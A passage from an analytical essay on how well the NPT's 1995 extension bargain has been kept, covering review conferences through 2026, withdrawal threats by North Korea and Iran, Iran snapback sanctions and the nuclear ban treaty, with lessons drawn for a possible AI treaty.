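Of the promises in the 1995 Principles and Objectives, the one with a deadline fared best. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as required, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed it. The 1995 text also asked for "utmost restraint" until a ban took effect, but China tested a weapon four days after the NPT became permanent, and France resumed testing in September 1995, before both stopped in 1996.

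The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine holdouts, including China, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Rauf reports that China says it will ratify when the United States does, while Egypt and Iran link their ratification to Israel giving up nuclear weapons. None of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states has announced a nuclear explosion since 1996, but that restraint is less secure now that the United States has accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020 and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

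The 1995 conference also called for immediate negotiations on a treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. The negotiations were supposed to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, but they have not begun. The nuclear-weapon states are partly to blame. Squassoni (2009), in *Grading Progress on 13 Steps Toward Disarmament*, notes that China and Russia insisted for years on linking the subject to talks on outer space, and that in 2004 the United States proposed a treaty without verification. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT, would also have to agree to negotiate.

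Reductions in arsenals are harder to judge, because the 1995 text asked only for "systematic and progressive efforts". Rauf wrote in early 2020 that Russia and the United States had each cut their arsenals by more than 80 percent from their Cold War peaks. France and Britain had capped theirs, and France had dismantled its test site and its plants for making weapons material. Reductions continued steadily for about two decades after 1995.

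The trend has since turned. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The overall total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Part of the 130 reflects better information about Russia rather than new weapons, so one year's increase is weak evidence by itself. Governments' stated plans are stronger evidence:

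- **China** went from around 600 warheads to around 620 during 2025, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other.
- **Britain** raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021.
- **France** announced in March 2026 that it would increase its number of warheads.
- **Russia and the United States** hold about 83 percent of usable warheads, and both will probably deploy more in the coming years, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

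New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Arab states have spent three decades trying to get the 1995 resolution on the Middle East carried out. The 2000 conference called on Israel by name to join the NPT. The 2010 conference scheduled a meeting for 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but the organisers postponed it and never set a new date. Egypt walked out of a preparatory committee in 2013, the first walkout in the treaty's history, saying it could not keep agreeing "on outcomes that do not get implemented". In 2018 Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where they could win by majority vote, and it set up an annual conference on the zone. Israel has declined to attend, and the zone does not exist. The nuclear-weapon states could not have delivered it by themselves, since Israel never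 joined the NPT, but the United States could have pressed Israel harder.

Two other promises went largely unfulfilled. The nuclear-weapon states have not given their NPT partners a general, legally binding assurance against nuclear attack. Suppliers also sold nuclear items to India, which does not accept the full inspections that the 1995 text required of buyers. As Rauf points out, the promises on inspections, safety and civilian energy were kept much better. The non-nuclear-weapon states have also largely kept their commitments, and only North Korea has left the treaty and built weapons.

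### The thirteen steps of 2000

The 2000 conference is the best case for review without an extension vote. Prospects were poor because the US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty a few months earlier, India and Pakistan had tested weapons in 1998, and talks on further US-Russian reductions had stalled. Yet 157 states agreed on a document of more than 150 paragraphs that assessed the past five years and set goals. According to VCDNP, no other review conference has done both by consensus.

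Much of the credit belongs to the New Agenda Coalition, which Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden had formed in 1998. Its members came from several regions and groupings. Unlike the Non-Aligned Movement before the 1995 vote, they spent two years working out specific disarmament measures and promoting them through UN resolutions before bringing them to the review conference.

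The result was a list of 13 "practical steps". They included early entry into force of the test ban, a fissile-material treaty within five years, deeper US-Russian reductions, fewer short-range weapons, lower alert levels and regular reports. The nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This commitment was firmer than the "ultimate goal" of 1995 and did not depend on general disarmament of conventional forces.

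Squassoni argues that the nuclear-weapon states agreed to the steps in 2000, when they no longer needed anyone's vote, because they could not retreat so soon from commitments that had been crucial to the indefinite extension. If so, the 1995 vote still gave the weaker parties some leverage five years later, but that leverage did not last. The Bush administration announced in 2001 that it would not seek to ratify the test ban. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the states had promised in one of the steps to preserve and strengthen. The withdrawal also ended the prospects of the START II reductions treaty. In 2004 the administration rejected verification for a fissile-material treaty. France repudiated the steps as a package, and Russia privately agreed.

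Squassoni graded each of the five nuclear-weapon states on each step for the years 2000 to 2008. All five kept to the moratorium on testing, and the United States, Britain and France announced unilateral cuts, but no state had fully acted on its undertaking to eliminate its arsenal. She also found a trade-off that any drafter of benchmarks will face, because the more specific a step is, the less likely states are to carry it out exactly as written or on time, but a vague step lets the nuclear-weapon states decide for themselves what counts as compliance.

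The 2005 conference then failed. Delegates spent much of it arguing over the agenda, and the United States and France tried to keep any reference to the 13 steps out of the text. The other members had no procedure for holding the two states to account for abandoning their earlier commitments, and a review conference could not even repeat those commitments without the consent of the states that had abandoned them.

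### The action plan of 2010

The next conference went better, helped by President Obama's support for a world without nuclear weapons and a new US-Russian arms reduction treaty. Members could not agree on an assessment of the past, so the conference president issued one on his own authority. They did agree on a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament.

*Monitoring Report The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) assesses how far states had carried out each of the plan's actions by February 2015. The table gives the results.

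| Subject | Clear progress | Limited progress | No concrete progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarmament | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Civilian nuclear energy | 11 | 6 | 1 |

The monitors worked for Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, and may have graded the nuclear-weapon states severely. They also acknowledged that verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate" made many actions hard to measure. Comparing the three subjects is still informative because the same people applied the same method to each. States had made clear progress on about half of the non-proliferation actions and fewer than a quarter of the disarmament actions. Some of this gap may come from the drafting, since many non-proliferation actions only asked states to continue what they were doing.

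The disarmament actions also required little. The plan had committed the five nuclear-weapon states to engage with one another on stockpile reductions, alert levels and the role of nuclear weapons in their policies. They met several times but concentrated on a glossary of nuclear terms, which was not part of the plan. Before the 2015 conference, nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies argued that the plan was long-term and that members should simply extend it for another five years.

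### The failures of 2015 and 2022

In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. This protected a state outside the NPT, but the members lost the whole text, including everything they had negotiated on disarmament and energy. The five nuclear-weapon states had already weakened one of their earlier concessions in a joint statement at the review conference. They again tied nuclear disarmament to "general and complete disarmament", which Rauf regards as a retreat from the understanding reached in 2000.

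American policy moved further in 2018, when the United States proposed in a paper that all members share responsibility for creating the conditions for disarmament. What the nuclear-weapon states owed would then depend partly on what everyone else did first. In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for the reverse, that their own obligations depend on what the nuclear-weapon states did, but had not obtained it.

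The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia alone blocked the final document, because the text referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied. Russia drew some public criticism, but it continued the occupation and remained a party to the treaty.

### The 2026 conference

The most recent conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. In 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection, and in February 2026 they had attacked Iran again. Inspectors had lost track of some of Iran's nuclear material. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran becoming one of the conference's more than thirty vice presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

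The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid the usual rush by circulating a draft at the start of the second week. He produced four versions according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and five according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), which also reports that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

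The disarmament section lost the most. The UN's account lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first version and the last, including:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons
- criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals
- references to a successor to New START and to policies of no first use
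- moratoriums on producing fissile material
- stronger wording on legally binding security assurances.

The second item concerns the central issue in the 1995 bargain. Non-nuclear-weapon states had always maintained that in making the treaty permanent they had not accepted the five arsenals as permanent. In 2026 they could not keep a sentence saying so in a non-binding document. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, adds that the last version only "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, while an earlier one had reaffirmed them. A passage on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, which only Russia had opposed, also disappeared.

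The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about Ukraine, China's build-up and testing, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together "methodically" to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate future arms control discussions, rather than for negotiations. The most damaging finding for review by consensus may be that the leading states did not need to veto anything in public, because the conference president knew they could and kept removing what they disliked.

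One reform came close to adoption. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present national reports and discuss them with other members in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (hassanelbahtimy, 2026), an account of the final hours, reports that the version issued at midnight before the last day limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". The phrase was unclear, but a private plenary would probably have excluded civil society groups and international organisations.

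By then the main unresolved passage was paragraph 15, on compliance with inspections. Its last clause was that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping that clause. Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

Viet could have made the objectors refuse the text openly by putting it to the conference, but he chose not to. "No one blocked consensus", he told reporters, because he had seen that there was none and had not put the document forward. He said he wanted to remain neutral. His choice was understandable, since tabling the text would have put the blame on Iran if it included the Iran clause and on the United States if it did not. But it also spared every government public embarrassment, which is nearly the only penalty a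 review conference can impose.

The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. China and Russia objected to adopting one part of the package without the rest, and the proposal failed. It was the third review conference in a row to end without a substantive document.

Observers disagree about how much Iran contributed to the conference's failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the conflict the primary cause, though it adds that the conference might have failed anyway for another reason. Rauf treats the Iran clause as a trigger and blames the nuclear-weapon states' refusal to accept disarmament commitments. Rauf's emphasis is more useful for the question of enforcement, because if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, members would have adopted a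 text with no specific or time-bound duty to disarm. The last draft had lost so much of its content that, in hassanelbahtimy's account, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how much a weaker party can gain from a veto. The United States wanted the Iran clause and said it was ready to join consensus on the last draft, so Iran had something to withhold. Iran's refusal kept the criticism out of an agreed document, but it did not secure a condemnation of the attacks or a promise not to repeat them.

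### Before and after the extension

The first four review conferences took place before the 1995 decision on extending the treaty. If the pending decision put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, those conferences might have gone better than the later ones.

| Conference | Extension decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Ahead | Final declaration |
| 1980 | Ahead | No final declaration, mainly because of disputes over disarmament |
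| 1985 | Ahead | Final declaration, which recorded a disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | Ahead | No final declaration, mainly because of the test ban |
| 1995 | Taken | The 1995 package, but no agreed review of the past five years |
| 2000 | Past | Full final document with 13 steps |
| 2005 | Past | No substantive document |
| 2010 | Past | Action plan, with a review issued by the president alone |
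| 2015 | Past | No substantive document, after a dispute over the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | Past | No substantive document, after Russia objected |
| 2026 | Past | No substantive document, and no text tabled |

Two of the four review conferences before 1995 succeeded, compared with two of the six since. That difference means very little, because half would have succeeded in both periods if Russia had accepted the 2022 text.

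Agreement on a document is also a poor measure of whether states keep their promises. In 1985 the arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. According to Chatham House, the United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated to reach consensus. The declaration said that all members "except for certain States" deeply regretted the lack of a test-ban treaty, and then gave the dissenters' view. This wording did not bring a test ban any closer, though it was probably more honest than the drafting of 2026, when the conference president removed the subjects on which members disagreed.

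Warhead counts are a better test, and they do not support the idea that the extension vote gave other members leverage over the superpowers. The world had roughly 38,000 warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in the mid-1980s. The superpowers built up their arsenals for the treaty's first 15 years even though the other members would one day decide its future. The vote may have been too far off to influence them.

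The big reductions in nuclear arsenals began in the late 1980s, as the 1995 extension vote approached, but the Cold War was ending at the same time. Washington and Moscow agreed most of these cuts with each other, for reasons that had little to do with the NPT calendar, and they went on cutting for two decades after the vote. The trend reversed only after relations among the United States, Russia and China had deteriorated badly. This suggests that rivalry between the nuclear-weapon states did more to determine the size of their arsenals than whether an extension vote lay ahead.

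The test ban is the most likely exception, since the approaching 1995 extension vote seems to have sped it up, but relations among the five nuclear-weapon states were also unusually good in 1996. No later review conference got them to conclude a disarmament treaty by a set date.

The record after 1995 therefore supports only the conclusion that review conferences alone did not get the nuclear-weapon states to keep the promises they had made in return for a permanent treaty. Nobody can tell from it how much better a treaty with periodic votes would have done, because the whole period without votes came after the Cold War.

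### What reviews can still do

Review conferences have had some benefits that would be worth having in another treaty. Rauf notes that they are the only forum where the five nuclear-weapon states answer for their nuclear policies. All five have submitted reports to preparatory meetings since 2000, although Squassoni found that the reports had no common format that would allow comparison. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, saw constructive discussion in the run-up to the 2026 conference about better reporting and ways to prevent accidental escalation, and expects it to continue.

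Reporting has not prevented growing secrecy. Britain decided in 2021 to stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and France made a similar decision in 2026. The end of New START also removed official data on Russian and American deployments. A duty to report gives weaker parties little information if each leading state can decide what to include.

Agreed benchmarks are more durable. Critics can still quote the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 back to them, and the 2010 conference reaffirmed it after the United States and France had tried to set it aside. In 2026 the five states spent four weeks working to delete language, which suggests they thought it could be used to do them some political harm.

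A determined majority can sometimes protect a benchmark too. In 2026 the United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft, but most other members insisted on keeping it. The last version still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and maintain their testing moratoriums, though Rauf says it lost a passage recognising a norm against testing. Like the 13 steps, this shows that weaker states can win wording when many of them want the same specific thing. In 2026 they were also defending something that already existed, which is easier than obtaining new reductions.

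Members could rely less on consensus. From 2017 to 2019 the chairs of the preparatory committee issued their own assessments of the treaty, and delegations welcomed them. The rules of procedure also allow a two-thirds vote, which would go further by letting a majority adopt a critical review over the objections of the five nuclear-weapon states. Rauf opposes abandoning consensus and thinks members should look for common ground. A majority review could at least record which promises the five had broken, though it would not compel them to disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the five has joined it.

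Some diplomats argued before the 2026 conference that the treaty could manage without agreed documents, since inspections and other daily work continue regardless. hassanelbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members remaining willing to invest in it. After the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, similarly said the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that they could fail to keep their disarmament promises and other members would still keep theirs on non-proliferation. Because there will be no further extension vote, a member that wants to end its own promises has to leave the treaty.

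## The right to leave the NPT: North Korea, Iran and withdrawal as protest

Under Article X.1 of the NPT, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state in the notice what the events were. The 1995 extension did not change these terms.

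The drafters took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. The departing state judges for itself whether events are serious enough to justify leaving, and nothing in the NPT lets other members or the Council refuse. Under the UN Charter, however, the Council can treat an exit as a threat to peace and impose sanctions. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there and could block any action against its own arsenal, even though the Council could punish a state that left in protest at those arsenals.

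Leaving the NPT has become harder since North Korea did so. The 2005 review conference set up a special body on withdrawals, as NTI's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* records, but agreed on nothing. In 2009 the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay. The Council also encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from a state that ends its inspections agreement.

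### What North Korea won by threatening to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it called the IAEA's bias.

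The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. The United States opened direct talks, which North Korea had long wanted. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the two governments issued a joint statement. The United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

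The crisis returned in 1994, when North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several weapons. The United States considered bombing the site. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its reprocessing plant and stayed in the NPT. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors.

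It is hard to say how much of this North Korea owed to the withdrawal notice. The notice probably led to the 1993 talks, but by the time of the 1994 deal the United States was mainly worried about the plutonium. The timing also helped North Korea, because Washington was preparing for the 1995 extension conference and a member's withdrawal would have made it harder to persuade the others to make the treaty permanent.

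By the earlier test, North Korea's threat was credible because it valued the treaty little and its freedom to build weapons a great deal (L above N). The United States also had a lot to lose, since a North Korean bomb would threaten two of its allies. Few NPT members meet both conditions. North Korea also bargained only for itself, and its deal did nothing to reduce the five arsenals. Its main leverage was a weapons programme that it could offer to stop, and a member that had kept its promises could make no similar offer.

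The deal broke down in late 2002, and the two reactors were never finished. The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the fuel shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Other governments doubted that a state could suspend its notice of withdrawal for almost ten years and then serve only the one remaining day. Some also argued that a state already in breach should not be able to use Article X.1 to escape. If North Korea did have to restart the three-month notice period, it would have ended in April 2003. The NPT's members have never ruled on the question, and chairs of NPT meetings avoided it by holding North Korea's nameplate themselves. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security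 Council demanded that the country retract its withdrawal, and the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

That has not brought North Korea back. It tested five more devices, and the Council responded with increasingly heavy sanctions. A panel of experts monitored those sanctions under a mandate that had to be renewed every year, until Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. Flatoff and Kimball report that a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme was dropped from the final draft at the 2026 review conference, apparently because Russia objected. The penalty for leaving the treaty now depends on relations among the nuclear-weapon states.

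### The 2015 Iran deal and its end dates

Iran used different clauses. In July 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme, nearly all with end dates, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return, they lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

| Limit on Iran | Term |
| --- | --- |
| UN embargo on conventional arms | 5 years |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missiles | 8 years |
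| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Security Council Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, with a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Promise under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons | No end date |

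Iran would almost certainly have refused permanent limits of this kind, so the deal fits Koremenos's view that states promise more when the promise is temporary. But the end dates gave the deal's American opponents their best argument. President Trump cited them in May 2018, less than three years into the deal, when he withdrew the United States and reimposed sanctions.

Iran could not make the United States return to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the text recorded that Iran would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran waited a year after the US withdrawal and then exceeded the deal's limits in stages, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021. This was easier to use than a threat to leave the NPT, because Iran could increase the pressure gradually and stop at any point. It brought the United States into indirect talks under President Biden,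 but these failed to restore the deal. A weaker party without an enrichment programme to expand would have gained much less from the same clause.

The arms embargo on Iran shows how much the default outcome mattered. In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend it, and only one other member voted in favor. Because the embargo needed a new decision to continue, it lapsed that October.

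### How snapback turned the veto round

Resolution 2231 set the opposite default for the main UN sanctions through snapback, the thirty-day trigger that Galbraith described. Once a participant had complained, any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could use its veto to restore them, and Russia and China could no longer use theirs to prevent it.

The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the snapback mechanism failed because Security Council members disagreed about who could trigger it. The United States gave notice in August 2020, two years after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and they treated the notice as having no effect.

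Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. The trigger was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to use it soon. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached a partial agreement with the IAEA on inspections, but the three governments considered it insufficient.

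On 19 September the Council voted against continuing the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also won only four votes. Both proposals had too few votes to pass, so nobody needed to use a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

Snapback worked as a legal device. Russia and China call its use invalid, but they could not prevent the Council's earlier resolutions from coming back into force. Snapback was less successful at changing what Iran did. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, and the return of sanctions did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. The three European governments had also used up their leverage, because they could not restore the same sanctions twice.

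On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to the original sanctions, but Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China opposed the decision. Snapback therefore let the Europeans restore sanctions that they could no longer have obtained by an ordinary vote.

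The snapback mechanism could also penalize only Iran. Iran was a participant and could apparently have triggered it, but that would only have restored sanctions on Iran. When the United States broke its side of the bargain in 2018, it lost no benefits automatically. Drafters of an AI treaty who wanted to protect weaker parties would have to reverse this. For example, a weaker party's complaint could suspend the leading states' access to some shared benefit unless the members voted to continue it. Galbraith's questions about who may trigger the mechanism and what they must show would be just as contentious in such a treaty.

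### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iranian officials have threatened for years to go further and leave the NPT. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave if European governments took its case to the Security Council. They took it there in 2025, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran had no plans to leave. Iran also stayed after the attacks of June 2025, the second round that began in February 2026, and the IAEA's report to the Council that September.

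Iran restricted inspections instead of withdrawing. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that parliament passed a law in 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, citing its failure to condemn the attacks. Arms Control Today reports that Iran has since allowed periodic visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones. Iran can therefore offer wider access in negotiations, and Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that it would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

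The threat to leave became more prominent that month. A memorandum signed in June had given the United States and Iran sixty days to negotiate a final settlement, but the period ended in August without one. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, then said that a decision on the NPT would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). His conditions for ending the war, none of which concerned nuclear disarmament, were an end to fighting on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of a naval blockade.

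The next day a member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper report, also quotes a colleague on the parliament's national security committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could bring further harm.

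Ardestani identified a weakness in threatening to leave. A state that gives notice before it has a weapon reveals its possible intentions three months ahead, while its enemies can still attack. North Korea claimed to need only one more day of notice, and its artillery within range of Seoul already made attacking it very dangerous. Iran has been bombed twice while still a member, so it might gain little by staying. But leaving could make a third attack more likely, and Iran would probably lose some Russian and Chinese support.

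In October a reporter asked whether the government meant to use the bill as diplomatic leverage. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the debate very serious and said Iran was a member "for now", according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). The American midterm elections in November appear to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November Baghaei said Iran had still not decided whether to withdraw. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) adds that parliament was considering withdrawal and that Rezaei had said Iran might leave if military action resumed.

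So far Iran has not obtained any of Rezaei's conditions through the threat. The threat may have made the United States more interested in a settlement, but the war and Iran's grip on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz gave Washington stronger reasons to talk. The threat becomes a little harder to believe each time Iran stays in the treaty after an event it had said might make it leave.

### Could members leave together?

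Joelien Pretorius of the University of the Western Cape and Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp have proposed using the right to leave the NPT to press for disarmament. In *Ditch the NPT* (2021) and later work, they argue that the permanent treaty helps the five nuclear-weapon states present their arsenals as legitimate while doing little to reduce them. Non-nuclear-weapon states could leave, or threaten to leave together, unless the five disarmed. After leaving, these states could still renounce nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans them for all its members.

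Article X.1 would probably allow states to withdraw in protest at slow disarmament. Slow disarmament is not an obvious "extraordinary event", but each state decides that for itself, and the subject clearly falls within the treaty. A group of states could give notice on the same day and revoke it if they got what they wanted before the three months ran out. In effect, this would recreate, for three months, the deadline that the members gave up in 1995.

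Whether members would dare to do it depends mostly on what they would have left afterwards. In the earlier illustration (P = 10, N = 6, L = 2), holding out was worthwhile if the chance of lapse was below one half. L, the value of having no treaty, was low because the party would lose the security it gets from its neighbours' restraint. If its neighbours all moved to the TPNW, it would keep most of that security. If L rose to 5 as a result, the limit would become (10 − 6)/(10 − 5), or four fifths. If the party might also back down, holding out would be worthwhile when success was more than a quarter as likely as lapse, whereas before success had to be more likely than lapse.

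This is better than an extension vote with nothing to replace the treaty, but it also makes the threat less frightening. The five nuclear-weapon states mainly want the NPT to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If a hundred states leave and promise under another treaty never to acquire it, the five lose some legitimacy but keep most of that benefit. They would worry much more if states that might build weapons left, and those states' neighbours would fear that too.

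The threat also invites free riding, because if the five disarmed, every state would benefit, including those that had not joined it. Suppose one more government's notice raised the chance of success by half a percentage point. Disarmament is worth 4 to that government (P − N), so giving notice is worth 0.005 × 4, or 0.02. A small threat to its trade or aid would outweigh that. The United States needed to win over a majority of the members in 1995, but against a collective exit it would only have to persuade enough of them to stay for the rest to look isolated, and it could start with the governments that cared least.

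A conditional pledge would reduce this problem. Governments could promise to give notice only once sixty others had made the same promise, so nobody would have to go first. But they would still face pressure while waiting for others to join, and allies that rely on American nuclear protection would be unlikely to sign.

Defenders of the NPT have a more basic objection, which is that a mass exit would give cover to the few states that want weapons, and the treaty's inspections and nearly universal membership would be very hard to rebuild. Supporters of withdrawal can reply that inspections rest on separate agreements with the IAEA, which states could keep or replace, and that most countries don't want nuclear weapons, with or without the NPT. This last point is convincing for Ireland or Mexico, but less so for Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb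 if Iran did.

Supporters have a better argument in the record of the review conferences, where thirty years of requests have not produced a schedule for disarmament. They can also say that a threat can be useful without being carried out, and that the approaching vote in 1995 brought some concessions forward. A credible joint notice of withdrawal might do the same for modest demands, such as reporting or assurances against nuclear attack. It seems much less likely to eliminate the arsenals, because the five nuclear-weapon states base the size of their arsenals mainly on one another's, and each would expect its rivals to wait for it to disarm first.

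No government has yet tested the idea. Egypt's walkout in 2013 was from a meeting, and it remained in the treaty.

### The ban treaty

Most dissatisfied states stayed in the NPT and supported an additional treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which took effect in January 2021. By late September 2025 it had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. Nearly all of them are also NPT members, and joining the TPNW did not require them to leave. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the countries under American nuclear protection.

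The TPNW has no end date. Its withdrawal clause repeats the grounds in the NPT but makes leaving slower.

| | NPT, Article X.1 | TPNW, Article 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests, as judged by the leaver | The same |
| Notice | Three months | Twelve months |
| Who receives it | All other parties and the UN Security Council | The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary |
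| If the leaver is at war | No special rule | It stays bound until it is no longer in the conflict |

The rule on war prevents a government from withdrawing when it is most likely to want a weapon. Under it, a state in Iran's position could not have left during the fighting of 2026. The rule makes a member's promise more reliable for its neighbours, but it removes most of the bargaining value of threatening to leave. States that had wanted more leverage over the nuclear-weapon states therefore bound themselves more tightly than before.

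The nuclear-weapon states still objected. At an NPT meeting in 2018, according to NTI, opponents of the ban called it an "alternative and contrary standard to the NPT", while its supporters said that the two treaties complemented each other. This suggests that the five states and their allies thought a rival standard would do them some political harm, though not enough to make them change their policies.

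TPNW members held the treaty's first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

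Six months earlier, NPT members had failed to agree on much milder language. Members of the ban treaty could reach consensus because the states they were criticising were not there to object. For the same reason, no nuclear-armed state has to carry out what they decided. The ban treaty's members are also still bound by every promise they made to the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so those states lost nothing they already had.

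## Fixed terms that released the leading states: Kyoto and New START

Critics of the 1995 extension regret that the NPT's members gave up an end date, but an end date also releases the most powerful states from their promises. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised states promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions for five years, after which several of the largest refused to accept new limits. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until February 2026, when it expired with no replacement.

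### Kyoto's targets had a term

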